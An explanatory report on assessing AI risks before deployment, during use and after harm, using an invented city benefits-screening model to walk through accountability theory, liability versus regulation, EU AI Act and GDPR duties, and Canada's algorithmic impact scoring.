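# Assessing the risks of AI systems before deployment, in use and after harm

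## What can be known before, during and after an AI system's use

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, is doing or has done, and to whom. An ex ante assessment takes place before deployment and relies on tests, analogies with similar systems and judgement. While the system is running, its operators can collect runtime signals, which are measurements or events that may indicate a growing risk or a harm. An ex post assessment is a retrospective investigation or audit of what the system did and whom it harmed.

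Suppose a city uses a model to screen applications for a benefit. It receives 2,000 applications a month, of which 1,900 are correct and 100 contain errors. The model flags some applications for investigation by a caseworker, which delays payment until the investigation ends. Flagging an application that contains an error may prevent a mistaken payment, but flagging a correct one makes someone wait for money they are entitled to. When the applications arrive, the city cannot tell which ones contain errors. It finds out for those it investigates, but may never find out for the rest.

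### Hazards, risks and harms

A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not any harm has come of it. In the benefits office, the main hazard is a flag on a correct application. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). One hazard can therefore carry several risks. Wrong flags are likely to delay payments briefly for many households, which is a mild harm, but in rare cases a long delay leads to eviction, which is a severe one. If the city has a second caseworker check each flag before payment stops, some of the risk goes away. The risk that remains after such safeguards is called residual risk.

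Harm is the injury or loss itself. Standards and regulations differ on what counts, but the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a proposal for common terms, notes that they generally concentrate on physical injury and on damage to health, property or the environment. A late benefit payment doesn't fit that list well, so an assessor who kept strictly to it could report no harm in a month when late payments left families unable to pay their rent. "Impact" is broader and covers any effect on people, groups or society, including good ones such as the correction of errors that the model catches.

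A provider develops an AI system or places it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. Under the AI Act's wording, as Digital Policy Alert reproduces it, an organisation is also a provider if it has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name, so a city that commissions a model may be both provider and deployer. In the invented case, a software company built and sells the model, so it is the provider, and the city is the deployer.

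Much confusion comes from treating a possible harm, a sign of harm and an established harm as one thing. Before launch, the late payment is only possible. If the number of flags jumps some months later, that is a sign of harm. The model may have begun to misread correct applications, but more applicants may also be making mistakes, or the city may have changed its form. To establish a harm, someone has to show that a particular person's application was correct, that the flag held up the payment and that the person was worse off for it. The OECD draws part of this distinction by defining an "AI incident" as an event that results in actual harm and an "AI hazard" as an event that is potentially harmful. (The ordinary sense of "hazard" is broader, since it isn't limited to events.) Neither term is specifically for signs of harm, which are most of what an office sees while a system is running.

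### What each moment can show, and what it leaves open to change

Before launch, the city can still refuse the model, narrow its use, have a person review each flag before it affects a payment, or demand a different design, and nobody has yet lost anything. But all the evidence at this stage is predictive. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list reasons why tests before deployment give a narrow view. A test usually examines a model alone, while the working system includes data collection, other software and the people who act on the output. After deployment, the data shift, users change their behaviour in response to the system, and people find uses that nobody intended. Developers can also design a system specifically to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

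For the benefits model, this means that a good score on last year's applications is evidence of how it handles those applications, but little evidence of what a tired caseworker will do with a flag in a busy month. Neither organisation has all the knowledge needed for a prediction. The NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, says that developers have privileged knowledge of the model, but that its actual impacts depend on the context in which deployers use it. It calls for developers to tell deployers the model's intended uses, and for deployers to report its actual effects back. It also accepts that any assessment before deployment will miss some risks.

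Once the system is running, the city can count flags, complaints and days of delay among current applicants. It can still pause the model or change how many applications it flags, which protects the next applicants and perhaps those whose investigations are open. But the city learns whether a flag was right only when the investigation closes, and it may never check an application that nobody flagged. Vadlamani and colleagues describe this as a general condition of deployed systems, in which the true answers may come late or not at all. They propose to treat auditing as a statistical problem of estimating, from noisy and incomplete observations, the risk that a system is breaking a limit set for it. They add that repairs at this stage have to happen fast, which rules out retraining the whole model.

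An investigator who comes afterwards can examine closed cases and logs and interview witnesses. This is the only stage at which anyone can say with confidence that a particular household was harmed, but by then it is too late to help that household pay its rent. The investigation can affect only compensation, the system's future and what happens to the people who ran it.

Even after an AI system has been used, the facts may not settle whether it was fair. COMPAS is a tool that US criminal courts have used to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it and argued that Black defendants were more often wrongly scored as likely to reoffend (false positives). The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to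 show that analyses of the same data can reach opposite verdicts when no one has specified what fairness requires. Later evidence cannot make up for that omission. If the courts had written down a criterion before adopting the tool, there would still have been an argument, but it would have taken place while they could still decline to use the scores.

### What accountability requires

Knowing what happened does not by itself make anyone answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht, gave a useful account of what else is needed. Writing about the European Union, he complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum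 can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

In practice, accountability has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and gives reasons for any failures. The forum then questions the information or the conduct, and finally passes judgment. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because it distinguishes being held to account from only providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

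Suppose the city's benefits department is the actor and the elected council is its forum. The ex ante assessment records, in the department's own words, which harms it foresaw, which it accepted and why. Without that document, the department can always claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Runtime records show when events happened. If the number of flags jumped in March, the council can ask who saw the figures and what they did in April. The ex post assessment establishes the harm and its cause, without which the council has nothing to judge. With only this last report, the council would know that families went unpaid but could not tell whether the department had been negligent or unlucky.

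All three documents can exist without any accountability. An impact assessment is a structured written account of a system's purpose, the people it affects, its likely harms and its safeguards. The city might publish its assessment on a website where no one has the standing to demand an answer. Bovens would call that transparency, which he treats as a prerequisite for accountability. Consulting applicants about the design is valuable for other reasons, but he classes it as participation because nobody there justifies past conduct or faces a judgement.

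Accountability in his sense concerns past conduct, but it also affects future conduct, because officials who expect hard questions adjust what they do. A forum may also demand an explanation before officials act. He mentions parliamentary committees, such as Denmark's active one, that make ministers defend their positions before they leave for Brussels. A council could similarly use an ex ante assessment to question the department while the launch is still a proposal.

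The city is accountable to more than one forum. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. A court examines whether the delay was lawful, while an auditor may examine what the investigations cost. Bovens is doubtful about social forums, such as interest groups and client panels, because they often lack the power to judge or sanction. This is a serious limit for benefit applicants, since a client group is the forum closest to them. Dividing accountability between the city and its supplier is a separate problem.

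### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Safety regulation sets the precautions organisations must take before any harm happens, so it depends on ex ante knowledge. Liability makes them pay damages afterwards, which requires ex post proof. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four conditions for deciding which of the two a society should prefer if it wants to reduce accidents at reasonable cost: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to administer.

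In his later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) explains when these factors favour liability and when they favour regulation. Liability is favoured when a regulator knows less than the firm, because the regulator will demand the wrong precautions. Liability deters less when the injurer cannot pay. A firm with $100,000 in assets that causes $1 million of harm can cover only a tenth of it, so it has less reason to take care. Suits are unlikely when victims do not know that something is harming them, as with an odourless carcinogen, and then the state is often the better enforcer. Liability is generally cheaper to administer because the expense arises only if harm occurs, but this advantage can vanish when an activity injures very many people and each must prove a separate loss.

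In the benefits case, the supplier and the city know the model far better than any regulator, and the city at least can pay for harm. But few applicants would sue, because someone whose money comes late may not know that a model was involved, and a few weeks' delay seldom justifies hiring a lawyer. On Shavell's reasoning, that is a strong argument for rules in advance, even though the other conditions are mixed.

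Shavell did not think the choice between regulation and liability had to be exclusive. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that using both is generally advantageous, because regulators lack information and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that a firm may not know how much care a court will later demand. Economists had mostly treated the two tools as substitutes, although governments routinely combine them. US drug makers, for example, must test a medicine before it is licensed and remain liable for it afterwards.

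The argument concerns negligence, the rule under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) set it out in the working-paper version. Let x be a firm's level of precaution, C(x) its cost and A(x) the expected cost of accidents, which falls as x rises. Society does best at the level b that minimises C(x) + A(x). The firm, however, pays for accidents only if a court finds its care too low. If R(x) is the probability of that finding, the firm minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x). Write q(x) for the probability density of the court's standard, that is, how heavily the firm's guesses cluster at x. At the socially best level, the slope of the firm's costs is then

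C′(b)(1 − R(b)) − A(b)q(b).

The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens the firm's incentive to take the last bit of precaution. The second reflects the opposite incentive, to take a little more care and be safely above the court's standard. When the standard is very uncertain, the firm's guesses about it are spread over a wide range, so q(b) is small, the first term is larger and the firm takes too little care. When the standard is nearly certain, the second term is larger and the firm takes too much. Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology, and their example of little uncertainty was car accidents. AI in a benefits office is surely closer to genetic engineering.

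A minimum safety rule helps in the uncertain case, because raising the minimum always raises the firm's care. Since liability still leads firms to exceed the minimum, the best minimum lies below b, the level a regulator would choose if the rule stood alone. Where firms already take too much care, adding a rule makes matters worse. The model assumes that firms know the rule exactly and that the state enforces it with certainty, and it leaves out bankruptcy and administrative cost. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in their comment *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, treated the article's central claim as a conjecture and completed the argument by adding one mild premise. Under these assumptions, the case for combining liability and regulation is sound, but it is not a basis for setting an exact level of regulation.

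The same choice is now in dispute for the most capable AI models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues in a blog post that approval systems require regulators to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks while experts still disagree about them, and that liability needs no such agreement. This is an advantage, but liability depends on what can be proved after the harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars think the opacity of AI decisions will usually make negligence infeasible to prove.

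Liability may also reduce the evidence available about AI risks. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for AI liability but concludes that it is not enough on its own, because a developer that expects to be sued has a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of its systems. In 2024 he had argued for building on tort law and said command-and-control regulation might be premature. He changed his mind as dangerous capabilities began to emerge, and now wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate, with independent parties checking that they do. Such a duty answers much of LawAI's objection, because a regulator can require a city or its supplier to test a model and keep the logs without first deciding how many wrongly delayed payments are too many.

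## Find out which assessments the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties of this kind, though most have yet to take effect. The heaviest apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. It can also be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as policing, employment or access to essential public services.

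The benefits model almost certainly falls under Annex III, which includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for public assistance. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives a benefit application as an example of a decision where it may be hard to tell whether AI has treated someone unfairly. Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. The supplier could argue that its model is exempt because it only prepares work for a caseworker, but a model that uses personal details to pick out suspect applications very likely profiles people.

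### Before use

Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management process. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. It must also judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act doesn't set a figure for acceptable risk, so the company selling the benefits model might decide that flagging as many as one in ten correct applications is tolerable. It would have to defend that choice to a regulator who asked.

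A conformity assessment, under Article 43, is how a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. For most Annex III uses, including decisions about benefits, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation and signs a declaration, without an outside inspector. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. A high-risk system may need a new assessment if the provider later modifies it substantially, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

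The deployer has a separate duty under Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment. It falls on public bodies, on private organisations that provide public services, and on companies that use AI to score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. Before first using the benefits model, the city must describe:

- the process in which it will use the model
- how long and how often it will use it
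- which groups of people the model is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people may suffer
- how staff will oversee the model
- what the city will do if the harms occur, including how applicants can complain.

The city sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, and enters a summary in an EU database. The Act doesn't require the city to get the authority's approval, consult applicants or score the risk. Much of the assessment will depend on what the supplier discloses. If the supplier gives only an overall accuracy figure, the city cannot work out how many of its 1,900 correct applications the model will flag each month.

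### During use

The provider of a high-risk system must build it to record events automatically (Article 12). Each organisation must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period (Articles 19 and 26). Six months is short for a benefits office. A family that loses its home after a late payment may not find a lawyer until the following year, and by then the city may lawfully have deleted the record of the flag. The city would do better to keep logs at least until the appeal period ends, as far as data protection law allows.

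Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the city has reason to think the model presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the model.

Article 72 makes the supplier, as provider, responsible for post-market monitoring. It must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Most of the useful data will be in the city's files, because only caseworkers learn whether a flag was right. The supplier must also write a monitoring plan as part of its technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template for this plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and is often called the AI Omnibus, removed that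 power and instead requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Its preamble describes the template as voluntary and says that providers should be free to fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, but it will make suppliers' records harder to compare.

### After harm

When a serious incident occurs, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition in its draft guidance on reporting. An incident is serious if it leads to:

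- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Few of the harms in the benefits example would qualify as serious incidents. A payment that arrives three weeks late is not one in itself, even if the family has to borrow to pay the rent. The supplier would have to report it if the delay seriously damaged someone's health, or if the model wrongly flagged applicants of one ethnic origin so often that the practice broke EU equality law. But a single case can't reveal such a pattern, so the duty to report it depends on someone having checked the figures.

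The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text of the law, gives the time limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states). A provider without all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

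The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately and then the authority. Some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly where the same company or group of companies has developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

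### When the duties begin

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started to apply. It postpones those rules to 2 December 2027 and the high-risk rules for Annex I products to 2 August 2028.

| Moment | Duty | Who owes it | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Risk management (Art. 9) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
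| Before use | Conformity assessment (Art. 43) | Provider | 2 December 2027 in practice | 2 August 2028 in practice |
| Before use | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | 2 December 2027, except critical infrastructure | Not required |
| During use | Logging (Arts. 12, 19, 26) | Provider builds it in; both keep logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
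| During use | Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | Provider | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2028 |
| After harm | Serious-incident reporting (Art. 73) | Provider, alerted by deployer | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards that support the Act were late. These are technical standards that the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Once the EU publishes a reference to one in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that its system complies. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission cited a lack of such standards for the high-risk requirements, and the preamble to the final regulation still describes them as delayed. The law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,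 amending the AI Act* also describes many of the standards and guidelines as unfinished. Without them, a company that assesses its own product must decide for itself what the requirements mean.

The regulation changes the dates much more than the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only postponed those demands. She says the delay for Annex III is seventeen months, but by the dates in the Official Journal it is sixteen.

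Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on sale or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from then on. The bans on certain AI practices apply regardless. According to the preamble, the exemption covers a type and model of system, so a supplier that lawfully sold one copy before that date can go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private deployers have no such final date. An April 2026 version of the Commission's answers to frequent questions wrongly gave the deadline for public authorities' systems as 31 December 2030.

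If the city starts using the benefits model in October 2027 and the supplier leaves its design alone, neither has to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030. If the supplier significantly redesigns the model in 2028 to reduce wrong flags, all the requirements apply immediately. The exemption spares organisations from reassessing old systems, but gives them a reason to sell early and put off improvements.

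### Whether monitoring and incident reporting already apply

The amending regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Provisions that were not postponed and had no other start date began to apply on 2 August 2026. On this basis, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the duties in both articles as binding since that day on providers of products under Section A of Annex I. Digital Policy Alert describes the amendment as bringing the duties forward because its earlier entry gave August 2027 as the start date for product systems.

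The wording of Article 113 offers an argument for this. The original version postponed the classification of products as high-risk together with "the corresponding obligations" in the rest of the Act. The new version leaves those words out and names three sections instead. White & Case also describe the deferral as limited to Chapter III, although their example of a duty that still applies is transparency.

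Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, says incident reporting starts when the high-risk rules do, in December 2027 and August 2028. The page gives no reasons, but there are several in the Act. Articles 72 and 73 bind only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed. Providers monitor their systems under Article 72 to check compliance with requirements that nobody has to meet yet. The city's duty to watch the model and alert the supplier is also in a postponed section, so if Article 72 applied now, the supplier would have to monitor the model without any right to expect the city's help.

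The argument from chapter numbers would also mean that Article 43, on conformity assessment, already applies, because it is in Section 5 of Chapter III, which the regulation did not postpone either. But it would make little sense for companies to certify now that they meet requirements that start in 2027.

Article 111(2) is even harder to reconcile with the August 2026 date. Every high-risk system in use today went on the market before the Chapter III rules apply, so each one falls under the exemption for existing systems, which covers the whole Act except the prohibitions. As written, the exemption applies before the deadline as well as after it, although legislators may have meant to protect old systems only after the deadline and not considered the months before it.

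The later dates are therefore the better reading, though official guidance does not settle the point. In September 2025 the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of reporting, but the Annex III rules were then due to begin on the same day. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 73 has no start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the amendment, notes that the Commission had still not published the final reporting guidance and that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for some systems. A supplier that learns of a death or a discriminatory pattern should probably report it anyway, since an unnecessary report does little harm and failing to file a required one could lead to a penalty.

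### Other laws and voluntary frameworks

The city cannot wait until 2027 or 2030 to assess the benefits model, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here, the controller is the city. It must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. If a high risk remains, the city must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. This is stricter than the AI Act, which only requires the city to notify an authority of its impact assessment.

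The two assessments overlap, and the amended AI Act lets a deployer include or refer to parts of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. The AI Office must develop a questionnaire for deployers, and the European Commission says it is preparing guidelines with a template. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reported after the AI Omnibus took effect that these were still under negotiation.

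General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, come under a separate part of the AI Act. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that this reporting duty is separate from the one in Article 73. Providers can voluntarily sign a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show how they comply. The duties are binding whether or not they sign, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement starts.

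Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must write a safety framework, assess a model's systemic risks before release, and name who is responsible for those risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the last commitment as covering four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

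California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also concerns only the most powerful models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the most extensive duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law's definition of catastrophe would not cover a benefits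 model that wrongly delayed payments to every household in California.

The duties are narrower elsewhere. Canada requires federal departments to complete a scoring questionnaire before automating decisions, and New York City requires audits of some hiring tools.

Two voluntary frameworks give more help with method. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2023, organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, explains how to carry out and document an impact assessment, including when to repeat it and whom to involve. The city could use either to organise its own assessment, or require its supplier to follow one in the contract. Neither is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following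 them creates no presumption that the model complies.

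## Assess the risk before deployment

The work follows much the same order whichever framework the city adopts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that most standards share: set the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk, identify what could go wrong, work out how likely and how serious it is, compare the result with the criteria, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. Mistakes at the start do the most damage. If an assessor describes the system too narrowly, the assessment will leave out some of the people the system affects, and later calculations will not correct the omission.

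### Describe the system and the people it affects

The city first writes down the model's purpose, which is to pick out applications likely to contain errors so that a caseworker can check them before the city pays. "Improving benefit processing" would be too vague, because almost any result would satisfy it. The written purpose also rules out using the model to decide who is entitled to the benefit, or treating a flag as evidence of fraud.

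The next step is to set the system boundary, which determines what the assessment covers. It should include the application form, the data the model receives, the score at which the model raises a flag, the caseworkers and their queue, and the city's payment rule. The supplier will probably want to include only the model, which is the part it sells and can test, but how long a family waits for its money depends on the payment rule and on how many caseworkers are free. Canada's federal rules are similarly broad. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover systems that only assist an officer as well as those that decide alone, so having a person sign the decision doesn't exempt a department from an assessment.

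The people affected include applicants and the partners and children who live on the payment. They also include people whose applications contain errors, many of whom will have made an honest mistake and be entitled to most of the money, and caseworkers, who will have a new queue to work through. The assessor also needs to know whose files will be unusual compared with the past cases used to train the model, such as those of people with irregular earnings or two addresses. Caseworkers and advice centres can probably name some of these groups before anyone analyses the data.

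### Identify hazards and misuse

The main hazard is still a flag on a correct application, but examining everything inside the boundary reveals others. The model may miss an error, leaving a family to repay money it has already spent. A caseworker who trusts the model may keep searching a correct file until something looks wrong. If a data feed fails, the model may flag every application with a missing field, making everyone wait longer.

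Misuse means using the system for something other than its stated purpose. In the benefits office, a manager short of money could lower the score at which the model raises a flag, which would hold back more payments until the next financial year. Another department could ask for the list of flagged people and treat them as fraud suspects. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems, meaning general-purpose models whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools that people give them. The city has less excuse for not listing misuse scenarios, because its model does only one thing. It can identify many of them by asking who would want a list of flagged applicants and why.

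### Turn test results into a forecast

Suppose the supplier runs the model on past applications for which it knows the right answer. The model wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 correct applications, or 2%, and catches 60% of those with errors. Applied to the city's monthly figures, these rates give a forecast:

| Applications | Number a month | Share flagged in the test | Flags | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
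| Correct | 1,900 | 2% | 38 | 1,862 |
| With errors | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| All | 2,000 | | 98 | 1,902 |

The city should therefore expect 98 flags a month, 38 of them false alarms. The false-alarm rate is only 2%, but correct applications outnumber incorrect ones by 19 to one, so a caseworker who opens a flagged file will find nothing wrong almost two times in five. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 96% accuracy, because the model handles 1,922 of 2,000 applications correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

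The forecast depends on several assumptions, which the city should write next to the number:

- The volume and mix of applications stay the same. If only 50 applications a month contained errors, the same model would produce 39 wrong flags and 30 right ones.
- Future applications resemble those in the test. They may not if the supplier used old investigation files, because caseworkers already had some reason to suspect those applicants.
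- The supplier's "right answers" really are right.
- The city runs the same version of the model, with the same form and the same flagging score.
- Applicants and caseworkers don't change how they behave once the model is in use.

Even if all this holds, 1,000 applications is a modest sample. With 20 wrong flags in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 25 to 58 wrong flags a month. The city should ask for the same interval for the 60% figure, which may be based on far fewer cases.

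An average can also hide a much higher rate of wrong flags in one group. If 100 of the test applicants had irregular earnings and received ten of the 20 wrong flags, their rate would be 10%, against 1.1% for everyone else. The supplier can check this only if the test data record who has irregular earnings.

All of these figures concern likelihood. To assess severity, the city needs evidence that the supplier doesn't have, such as how long investigations take, how many applicants have savings and what local landlords do when the rent is late. Past complaints and advice centres' case files are a reasonable place to start. The city may then want to combine likelihood and severity in one score, although the formulas for this have faults.

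### Choose safeguards and judge what remains

The strongest safeguards reduce the harm from a wrong flag even if no one notices it. The city could pay the undisputed part of a claim while it investigates the rest, or release the whole payment if the investigation runs past a deadline. A letter telling applicants how to complain is weaker because it relies on someone already short of money to get the mistake corrected. Raising the score at which a claim is flagged would reduce wrong flags but miss more errors, so the city should compare test results at several scores before choosing one.

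Safeguards need testing as much as the model does. A second caseworker who reads the first one's notes may simply agree with them. The city can test for this by giving the second caseworker old files, including some with flags that turned out to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong flags the caseworker catches.

Whether the residual risk is acceptable depends partly on what the city would do without the model. If the city picked 98 applications at random each month, it would catch about five errors and delay about 93 correct applications. The model catches 60 errors and delays 38 correct applications, which is a large improvement. But if the city currently checks nothing before paying, the model would add 38 delays in return for catching 60 errors. Deploying it would then be much harder to defend, even though the test results are the same.

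Someone with the authority to refuse then has to approve the launch. The record should give that person's name and the date, the version of the model, the forecast and its range, the harms they accepted and any objections from staff. It should also state the conditions of approval, and "approved subject to monitoring" is too vague to hold anyone to. For example, approval could lapse if the supplier changes the model, the city changes its form or anyone lowers the flagging score, because each of these changes breaks an assumption behind the forecast.

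### Canada's scoring questionnaire

Canada's federal departments do part of this work with a scoring questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires them to release the results before a system goes into production. Under the current scoring rules, in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), answers to 65 risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and answers to 41 others add up to a mitigation score. Each question is weighted by how much risk it adds or removes.

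| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The data a system uses can therefore add slightly more to the score than its effects on people's rights, health and income.

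A department deducts 15% from its raw impact score if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, and nothing if it earns less. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project at one of four levels, each with its own duties under the directive. The table shows the main duties as they stood in 2024.

| Level | Share of maximum | Points out of 169 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
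| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 | Publish a general explanation of common decisions |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | 44–84 | Also peer review and notice to the people affected |
| III: high | 51–75% | 87–126 | Also staff training, contingency plans, a final decision by a human, and approval by the deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | 129–169 | As Level III, but the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve |

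The published ranges use whole percentages, so a score of 43 points, or 25.4%, falls between Levels I and II unless the department rounds it. The gap matters because peer review is compulsory from Level II upwards, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, testing and monitoring outcomes, and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

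Two departments might each plan a benefit-screening model with a raw impact score of 90, or 53% of the maximum. The first earns 61 of 77 mitigation points (79%) and gets no deduction, so its score stays at 90 and its project is at Level III. The second earns 62 points (80.5%) and deducts 13.5, which lowers its score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and puts its project at Level II. Because of that one-point difference, the 2024 duties do not require the second department to have a human make the final decision or the deputy head approve the system.

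At other scores, the deduction may not change the project's level or duties. A raw score of 110, for example, falls to 93.5, which is still Level III. A department can also get the deduction without consulting anyone, because it needs only 62 points and the mitigation questions that don't concern consultation are worth 67.

Departments complete the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers match what they built. They must also review it on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat recommends that a team with a mix of expertise complete it, and departments may have to produce documents to support their answers. At the start of design, departments have no model to test, so they must base the first score on plans and judgement.

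Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, because a department that hasn't checked whether its system will create barriers for disabled people could score lower than one that has checked and found that it will.

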